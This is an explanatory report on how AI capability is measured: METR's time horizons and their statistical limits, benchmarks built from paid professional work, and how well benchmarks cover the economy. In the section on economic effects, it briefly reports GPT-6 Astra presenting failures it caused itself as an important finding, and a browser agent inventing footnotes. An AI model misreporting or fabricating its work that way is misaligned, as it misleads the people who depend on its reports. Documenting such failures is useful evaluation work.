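| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
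| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after METR corrected a fitting error that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a fifth. The upper bound of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower bound. To estimate a model's horizon precisely, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the suite. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein stressed how imprecise this estimate was. In May 2026, METR added a warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

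### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would take, though people often think it means that a model can work unattended for two hours. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

The number also doesn't apply to all occupations. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 METR note on common misreadings that time horizons are fairly similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

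A two-hour horizon doesn't make it safe to delegate two-hour tasks. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Kwa warns against reading the example curve at success rates that high, but taken literally, it reaches 98% on tasks that take a person about 80 seconds. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

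A horizon is also hard to convert into time saved. A better agent may need help half as often, but its mistakes may take a person longer to fix. Kwa thinks researchers would need detailed records of how people spend their time with an agent, including writing prompts, waiting and checking its work.

### The people behind the times

METR's contractors are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Top engineers would probably be faster. The contractors are also new to the code, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. It says an expert who did similar work every day would probably take less time than they did. The horizon is therefore probably too long for judging whether a model can replace a colleague who has been in the job for five years.

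METR averages only the successful attempts, using the geometric mean. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another finishes in eight, and two give up after ten. METR would record √(2 × 8), or four hours. The ordinary average of the two successes is five hours, and counting the people who gave up would raise it further. METR left out failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher across the whole suite.

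METR has no measured human times for most of its longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that its task suite grew from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had successfully timed people on only five of those 31, compared with six of the earlier 14. For the rest, a researcher estimated the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

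Those estimates are rough. According to METR's analysis, 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could take two hours or thirty. Single timed attempts aren't much better, with 80% falling within a factor of three. The tasks with the longest recorded times are also more likely to be ones METR overestimated, which makes the best models' horizons too long. When METR tried to correct for this, those horizons fell by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

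Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, an essay by Nathan Witkin, argues that METR based its results on a tiny, biased sample of its staff's peers. This is a good reason to doubt the number of hours for any particular model, but it matters less for the trend. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical programmer, every task time and every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

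*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this in November by recalculating the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be between about 5 and 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

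ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that might change the trend. If the most skilled contractors took on the hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should relative to the easy ones, and METR would have underestimated growth. Kwa mentions a related concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the long tasks have only estimated lengths, so a consistent error in those estimates would distort measurements of how much progress sped up in 2025.

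### The choice of tasks and the shape of the curve

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the human times. When it switched to the January 2026 suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The models hadn't changed, and the change in testing software explained only a small part of the difference. Because the horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

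A few tasks can greatly change a model's time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from leaving out a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5, including one that it always completed and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks. METR thought the high scores were legitimate because Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of task in general.

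Improving a model's results can also lower its 50% horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happens because a single number, k, controls how steep the fitted curve is at every task length. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

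A more serious problem with the curve is that it assumes a given multiple of human time always makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They fitted

log odds of success = a − b × f(log t)

where a is the model's ability, b is a constant, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. In METR's equation, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allowed it to bend, but required it to have the same shape for all models, and also allowed for the fact that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

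They found that f is close to straight at most lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for these models than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

Their version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's kind of curve by all 12 measures they used, though the advantage was often small compared with the statistical error. Most of the advantage came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same answer. The paper therefore casts more doubt on estimates of how much models improved around 2023 and 2024 than on the recent estimates.

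Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability, a, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's plot, and closer to it than their own time horizons were. METR's plot may therefore be a better measure of models' general ability at software tasks than of the number of minutes assigned to each model. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, which comes directly from the data because the fitting doesn't use release dates. But they see no reason why f should stay straight for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

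### How far the trend can be extended

Extrapolating exponential growth has been useful so far, though the resulting forecasts have sometimes been too low. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that, on the long-run trend, the best horizon would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours because recent progress had been faster. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in March she called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

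METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at some fixed date. But in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's more detailed results on the January 2026 suite, and all four described the past about equally well but made very different predictions. According to Kwa, one influential forecast of when AI will be able to automate coding can shift between 2028 and 2050 depending only on how much faster each doubling is assumed to be than the one before.

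One reason to expect faster growth is that people also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed 50% success rate may be the wrong target. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead looks for the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's contractors. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

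Comparing models with people is sensible, but it makes the estimates extremely unstable. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at 16 hours, with k = 0.8, and people succeed half the time at eight hours, with k = 0.6. The model is then more reliable on tasks of up to 128 hours. If k for people is 0.7 instead, the limit rises to 2,048 hours, because the two curves are nearly parallel and a small change in slope moves their crossing point a long way. A forum post called *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, or about 840,000 years, shows how far off the estimates can be. In the discussion, the measure's author agreed that the horizons are quite sensitive to the human baseline. But a stronger baseline moved the estimated date at which models would match people only from early to late 2026.

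It is also unclear what a very long horizon means, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while people usually work with others on anything that takes months. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job on its own or would need the feedback a manager gives a person. METR can't tell from its data, because none of its tasks involved going back and forth with a human.

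### The November 2026 update

METR released a new version of the plot on 20 November. In the accompanying post, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that models are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming more difficult to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

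*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The two figures fit the earlier data, because at that rate a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 46 hours by September.

The estimate of a working week, or 40 hours, is still very approximate. If a consistent error in human times could move the new horizons by as much as it moved the old ones in ErnestScribbler's analysis, the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The growth rate matters more for planning. Kwa's colleagues originally extrapolated the seven-month trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Getting there from 40 hours would take about two more doublings, which is just over seven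 months at the new rate and a little over 14 months at the old one.

There is no sign yet that growth has sped up further. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's new capability index shows no break in its trend this year, even though OpenAI's base models have been improving at text prediction several times faster than before. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which affects benchmark scores but not text prediction.

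METR also tested judgment, which a script can't easily score. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Perhaps a design could meet the bar without being useful to METR itself. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

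These tasks are closer to what researchers do than fixing a bug with a known answer is. Sayash Kapoor, who criticized GPT-4's exam results, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short. But two kinds of task are too few to establish a growth rate, and a rating such as "borderline" can't be converted into hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

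### Whether messy work lowers the level or the growth rate

Models do worse on messy work, where the goal is vague, the situation changes or a mistake can't be undone. It's less clear whether their progress on such work is also slower. Suppose the best model has a 16-hour horizon on clean tasks and a one-hour horizon on messy ones, and the clean horizon doubles every four months. If the messy horizon doubles just as fast, it will be eight hours after a year. If it doubles every eight months, it will be under three hours, and the clean horizon will be about 45 times as long as the messy one, up from 16 times.

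The computer scientist Boaz Barak has argued for a constant discount, meaning that messiness lowers the line on METR's plot but not its slope. METR's equation shows what this would involve. If messiness multiplies the odds of success by some fraction m at every length, the new curve has the same shape, with a horizon of

h × m^(1/k)

With k at 0.86, cutting the odds to a quarter cuts the horizon to a fifth. If m and k stay the same as models improve, the discount stays the same too, and messy work lags behind by a fixed number of doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 16-fold discount is a delay of four doublings, or a little over 14 months. The discount would shrink if new models learned to handle vague goals, and grow if training mainly improved their performance on tasks that a program can check.

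METR's original paper supports a constant discount, but only for fairly tidy work. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on the more and less messy ones. The average task had only about three of the 16 signs and none had more than eight, while METR thought writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

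Tests in other fields also suggest that time horizons differ in level but grow at similar rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covered areas including self-driving and computer use. The data for any one benchmark were noisy, but together they suggested a similar exponential trend. In some areas, a time horizon makes little sense. METR found that the time people need for video-understanding tasks was a poor guide to which ones models could do, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a wide range of office work. Kwa mentions an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming in which a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, didn't predict whether models succeeded, and he doesn't know why.

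The strongest challenge to a constant discount comes from work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal tasks. He puts the best model's 80% horizon on METR-style tasks at 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When he uses the same models for both figures, the METR-style horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

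METR didn't measure the horizons in these comparisons. Naam extrapolated them from an index of other benchmarks, and his 80% horizon of 26.7 hours looks too high. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and the ratio in the example curve is a fifth. If the 50% horizon is now a working week, the 80% horizon should be roughly four to eight hours, which is still 20 to 40 times OpenAI's internal figure. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AI's horizon on real work at OpenAI would be about a year and a half behind its horizon on METR's tasks.

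Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. This is evidence against a constant discount, but it covers only four months, enough time for little more than one doubling on the METR trend. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since employees who trust a better model will probably give it harder work.

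Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which could greatly lower an 80% horizon. If 10% of tasks can't be done, a model has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and the 80% horizon of the two-hour model falls from 24 minutes to 11. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon. Progress would then look slow even if models were improving quickly on the tasks that can be done. Giving successive models the same messy tasks, after checking that people can finish them, would show whether the gap is really growing.

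## GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and other tests built from paid work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic check, and few paid jobs have either. Since 2025, several groups have built tests from work that professionals had already done for an employer or a client. These tests should be better evidence of whether a model can do work that people would pay for, but the same model can score very differently on them. In mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 79% on a version of one test, 22% on another test and 16% on a third.

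### Where the tasks come from

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations. Nine sectors each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and the benchmark includes the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. In each task, the model has to produce a spreadsheet, slide deck, diagram or other product on request, often using reference files. An expert needs about seven hours per task on average. The published scores come from 220 of the tasks, which OpenAI has made public.

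*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and 3D animation. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also built Humanity's Last Exam, got most of the projects from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The model gets the brief and the input files and has to deliver the whole project.

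*Agents' Last Exam* is a test from the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. To create it, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts for projects that had taken them days or weeks. Applying a colour filter to a video was too small a task, but moving a running cheetah into the video of another race was about right, because an editor has to track the animal, cut it out of its background and match the colours. A model works as an agent on a virtual computer with the professional software already installed, and has up to five hours.

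Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, its own Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

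All four groups left out work that is hard to turn into a self-contained task. GDPval has no tasks that depend on proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or talking to people. Mazeika and colleagues judged 43 of Upwork's 64 categories suitable and used projects from 23. They dropped projects that required human interaction and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Sun and colleagues needed outputs that a program could check, so they would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accept a request to reproduce a particular existing game. Clients presumably want new games more often than copies of old ones. Epoch could include tasks that only its own staff can judge, but it has just 11 tasks, all from one small research organization.

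### What counts as success

In GDPval, an expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. One comparison takes over an hour. OpenAI had each model attempt every task three times and had three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6% of them. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

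A score of 50% is slightly below parity, because ties count as successes. If the experts called 10% of the pairs a tie and split the rest evenly, the model would score 55%.

Disagreement between graders also affects the score. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time. If one product is always truly better and the experts make mistakes independently, each must be right about 82% of the time to agree that often, since 0.82² + 0.18² is roughly 0.71. A model whose work was truly better on 20% of tasks would then score 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18, or 31%, while one that was better on 80% would score 69%. Noisy grading therefore pulls scores towards 50%, which makes weak models look better than they are. Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, though, and in those cases neither product is truly better.

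A preference also doesn't show that the work was usable. An expert may prefer the less bad of two poor reports or, when both are good, choose the human's because it looks nicer. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A prompt telling it to check its work removed the squares and raised its score by five points.

Graders for the Remote Labor Index use a stricter standard. They decide whether the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still be unprofessional.

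The best agent in October 2025 met the standard on 2.5% of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score rose to 4.2% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, helped by better agent software. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best result went from about six projects to nearly a hundred in 13 months.

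Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed more than 94% of the time, but almost every project failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²). At a pass rate of 41%, random agreement would be only 52%, so measuring agreement again at that rate would be a much better test of the grading.

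The headline rate also gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $10,000 building design. If the 41.3% of projects that Fable 5.2 completed were the cheapest, each would be worth at most the median of $200, and together they would make up at most about 13% of the total value. Mazeika and colleagues therefore define a separate measure of dollars earned.

Agents' Last Exam mostly uses scripts for grading. A typical script first checks for a fatal error, such as a cutting tool that would collide with the workpiece, and gives zero if it finds one. Otherwise it awards points for accuracy. Sun and colleagues report both the average score and the share of tasks with full marks. The best system in their June 2026 paper, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5, got full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. It got full marks on none of the hardest group, partly because the builders had formed that group from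 tasks that most agents fail completely.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded each output against a list of what it would expect from an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all of them, and no model could do that reliably. Hong found the same in November with newer models.

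| Test | Who grades | What counts as success | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation | The expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | 47.6% | Parity with experts (GPT-5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | Trained graders and subject experts | A client would accept the whole project | 2.5% | 41.3% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Mostly scripts | Full marks on the task | 24.0% | – |
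| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch | Share of requirements met | No usable result on three trial tasks | 65% |

The GDPval result for GPT-5.2 and the three trial tasks come from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026).

### How 90% becomes 35%

Suppose a freelance project has ten requirements, and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit, its average score is 90%. But the chance that it meets all ten is

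0.9¹⁰ = 35%

So the same model would score 90% under Epoch's method and about 35% under a rule like the Remote Labor Index's, where one serious flaw fails the whole project. A small improvement on each requirement also greatly increases the share of projects completed. The model would complete 11% of projects if it met each requirement 80% of the time, and 60% if it met each one 95% of the time.

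This may help explain the sudden rise on the Remote Labor Index. If every project had ten independent requirements, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would mean the success rate on each requirement had gone from 69% to 92%. That is a big improvement, but it sounds much less abrupt than a sixteenfold increase in the overall score.

Real mistakes aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a job will get many parts of it wrong. On the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, Codex averaged 64.7% and got full marks on 38.1%. If each task had ten independent requirements and Codex met each one 65% of the time, it would get full marks on only about 1% of tasks. Codex averaged about 43% on the tasks where it didn't get full marks, since (64.7 − 38.1) / 61.9 = 0.43.

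Codex's average there is almost the same as the 65% that Epoch gave the leading models, but Epoch wrote that it would have rejected their work or sent it back on every task. An employer could delegate more than a third of the jobs Codex was tested on, but none of Epoch's tasks. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Restoring it as a twelfth task with full marks would raise the average only to about 68%, but a model could then take over one of the tasks.

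The evaluation company Mercor has tested recent models on GDPval's public tasks and on an extended, held-out set. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, an AI judge graded the answers instead of human experts, so its scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's original 47.6%.

| Model | GDPval, public tasks (AI judge) | GDPval, held-out set (AI judge) | Agents' Last Exam, full marks | Remote Labor Index |
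|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 24.0% | 6.3% |

Opus 4.8 beats Fable 5 on the public GDPval tasks but loses to it everywhere else. Fable 5 scored 13 points lower on Mercor's held-out set than on the public tasks, while the four other models that Mercor lists, including Opus 4.8, scored 23 to 27 points lower. The uneven drops suggest that some models gained more than others from familiarity with the public tasks or similar ones, though harder tasks could also lower every model's score.

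Scoring rules don't fully explain why results differ between tests. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam but much worse on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests require a complete result. Perhaps GPT-5.5 is better at work that a script can check than at design that has to please a client. The same model and agent software scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, but got full marks on only 23.3% of the Agents' Last Exam tasks that run on the same kind of computer.

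### How much of the economy the tests cover

Even a perfect score on these tests would leave most occupations unexamined. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations and their tasks. An AI model matched each benchmark question to the O*NET tasks it resembled. A task counted as covered if at least five questions matched it. By that standard, the benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, and only 208 of 923 occupations had any covered task.

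Having one covered task is a low bar. The 208 occupations average between four and five covered tasks, while an O*NET occupation typically has about 20 tasks in total. Benchmarks covered many of the tasks lawyers do but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

That 90% includes physical work, which nobody expects a language model to do alone, so it overstates the gap in tests of office work. Mercor also left out benchmarks on which the best models already score near the maximum, and limited how many benchmarks it included from any one group of occupations. It warns that an incomplete list makes coverage look too low. Mercor also has a commercial interest in finding gaps. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced that Mercor had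 raised $750 million to expand a business that provides evaluations and training data, and predicted that every job would need its own AI agents.

An academic study, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), found a similar imbalance in a different set of benchmarks. It mapped 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, onto the same government database. Most of the effort was in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Law received 0.3% of the examples and management received 1.4%, although 88% of management work is digital. Wang and colleagues think benchmark builders choose fields where tasks are easy to write down and answers easy to check.

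Law is covered much better in Mercor's map, which shows coverage for five of seven legal occupations. The two results are compatible because a few dozen legal questions can cover several tasks and still be a tiny share of a total that includes thousands of programming problems. GDPval is deliberately varied, and with only 220 public tasks it covered more kinds of skill than any other benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined.

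O*NET itself is incomplete. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks that O*NET doesn't list. A benchmark could include every listed task for those jobs and still miss part of what the workers do.

Some benchmark builders think covering the whole economy is the wrong goal. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few areas and many tasks aren't worth the price of a leading model. Their own test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology. This is a sensible way to track the most valuable uses of the best models, but it gives little idea of what AI can do in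 other jobs, such as a court clerk's.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI more widely, on simpler tasks. They collected more than 17,000 ratings of AI's work on over 3,000 text-based tasks from people in the relevant jobs. They found little evidence that AI's abilities surge in a few tasks at a time, as opposed to rising gradually across many. This makes it somewhat more likely that progress on the tested occupations extends to the untested ones.

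### Why high scores have not changed the economy more

GDPval was supposed to give early warning of AI's economic effects, but models matched its experts within months and the effects remained muted. Barton (2026) points out in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that AI still seems to be adding little, if anything, to productivity growth in US statistics.

Epoch AI said in February that benchmarks have to be quick to run and easy to grade, which restricts them to clean, self-contained tasks. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, tested models on three tasks from his own job. Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model, but the page gave wrong predictions and lacked some features. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about 40 comments it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into a newsletter but invented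 the footnotes. Ho estimated a 5% to 10% chance that models could do each task on the first try by the end of 2026, allowing two rounds of feedback for the article.

In October, Hong and colleagues added that developers design many benchmarks to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people, and that they sometimes train models for the tests. Their results suggest another reason, which is that work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest, and some of the mistakes are hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, which would have misled a manager who read only the conclusion.

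Epoch expects the economic effects to grow as models reach the full standard on more tasks, because people can then stop checking the work. If so, the economy could change slowly now and rapidly later, and average scores are a poor guide to the timing. If a model's score rises from 65% to 90% on every task, a person may still have to check all of them.

Sun and colleagues blame a lack of tests built from long, realistic jobs. They argue that once a field has a trusted benchmark, developers concentrate on it and practical use often follows. Their own analysis of failures suggests a shortage of professional knowledge. About three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach. Agents also tended to write improvised scripts instead of using the professional software they were given.

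Models may also already be able to do a great deal, with companies slow to use them. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread because firms and regulators had to change how they worked. Barton's experiment gives this view some support. Twelve junior accountants did simplified versions of tasks from a Mercor accounting benchmark and scored about 37% on average, usually taking half an hour to three hours. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right in under ten minutes each. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average, so there has been little time for any effect to show up in national statistics.

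Barton's study used only four tasks, all well defined, and Mercor had simplified them. An accountant who has to get missing figures out of a reluctant client may see little benefit from a model that does the calculation perfectly. But the result makes it hard to argue that models generally fail at ordinary professional tasks. It is also a reminder that employees often fall well short of a perfect score, so requiring 100% may be stricter than what employers get from their staff.

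The two main explanations lead to different predictions. If models can do only the clean parts of a job, even a company that uses them everywhere should see only modest gains, but if slow adoption is limiting the gains, enthusiastic early users should be moving far ahead of everyone else. Software developers who use models write much more code but release only somewhat more of it, which suggests that both explanations are partly right.

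### Working with a model instead of being replaced by one

In the Remote Labor Index, Agents' Last Exam and Epoch's reports, the model works without human help. An employee using the same model can explain the job, correct a misunderstanding, ask for another attempt or finish the work by hand. Critics can therefore argue that these tests understate how useful the models are.

Patwardhan and colleagues analyse a simple way of sharing the work, in which an expert tries the model first and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. With a single try, the expected time is

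time with the model = R + (1 − p) × H

where R is the time needed to get and check the model's work, p is the chance that it is usable, and H is the time the expert needs alone. The expert saves time whenever p is greater than R/H. For a seven-hour task that takes an hour to check, the break-even point is 1/7, or about 14%. If the model's work is usable 47.6% of the time, the expected time is 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours, a saving of a third. At 2.5%, the expert would take 7.8 hours and be better off without the model.

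By this reasoning, a model with a low automation rate can still be useful. If checking a 29-hour freelance project takes two hours, trying the model first saves time on average once it succeeds more than 7% of the time. Fable 5's automation rate of 15.8% would have been enough, although it probably succeeded more often on small projects, where checking takes up a larger share of the time.

Experts can also repair a flawed result instead of throwing it away. If a report that meets 65% of the requirements takes an hour to check and three hours to fix, the expert finishes a seven-hour job in four hours, even though a client would have rejected the original. Someone who has learned which jobs a model does well can also save time by using it only for those, whereas a test score averages over all the jobs.

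Better agent software also raises scores. Claude Opus 4.7 got full marks on 13.2% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam with Anthropic's own agent software and 20.4% with Cursor's. Attempts are cheap too, at $3 to $10 for one run by a leading agent. At a success rate of 24%, a fully correct result costs roughly $12 to $42 before anyone checks it. The experts' original projects took days or weeks.

Mazeika and colleagues accept part of this argument. They interpret GDPval's results as a sign that AI has great potential to assist people, but they built the Remote Labor Index to measure whether AI can do a whole project. A low score on the index is good evidence that clients can't yet replace their freelancers with AI, but not that AI is useless to those freelancers.

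The size of the benefit is harder to establish. OpenAI calculated GDPval's savings from scenarios like the one above, not by timing people at work. Fixing a model's work can also take longer than starting again, as Ho found with his article. In the British medical trial, people with a chatbot identified the right condition far less often than the chatbot did alone, so adding a person doesn't always improve the result. To measure the benefit directly, researchers could randomly assign GDPval's tasks to professionals with and without a model, and have experts grade the results blind.

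## Unsolved mathematical problems as a test

Experts who grade the same piece of paid work often disagree. Mathematicians have less trouble judging proofs, because a proof is either valid or not. In 2026, AI models began to prove things that no person had managed to prove, and these results are hard to dismiss as good test-taking. It's less clear how often the models succeed, or how much this skill helps with other work.

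### From contest problems to open ones

In July 2025, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The Sociable, a technology news site, reported that this was a gold-medal score. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, so 35 points is equivalent to five perfect proofs. The problems are new every year, which makes leaks unlikely. Wei, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team used a general-purpose model because they wanted methods that "don't just work for math". But pupils get four and a half hours for three problems and know that each has a fairly short solution, whereas a researcher may spend years on a question without knowing whether it has a solution.

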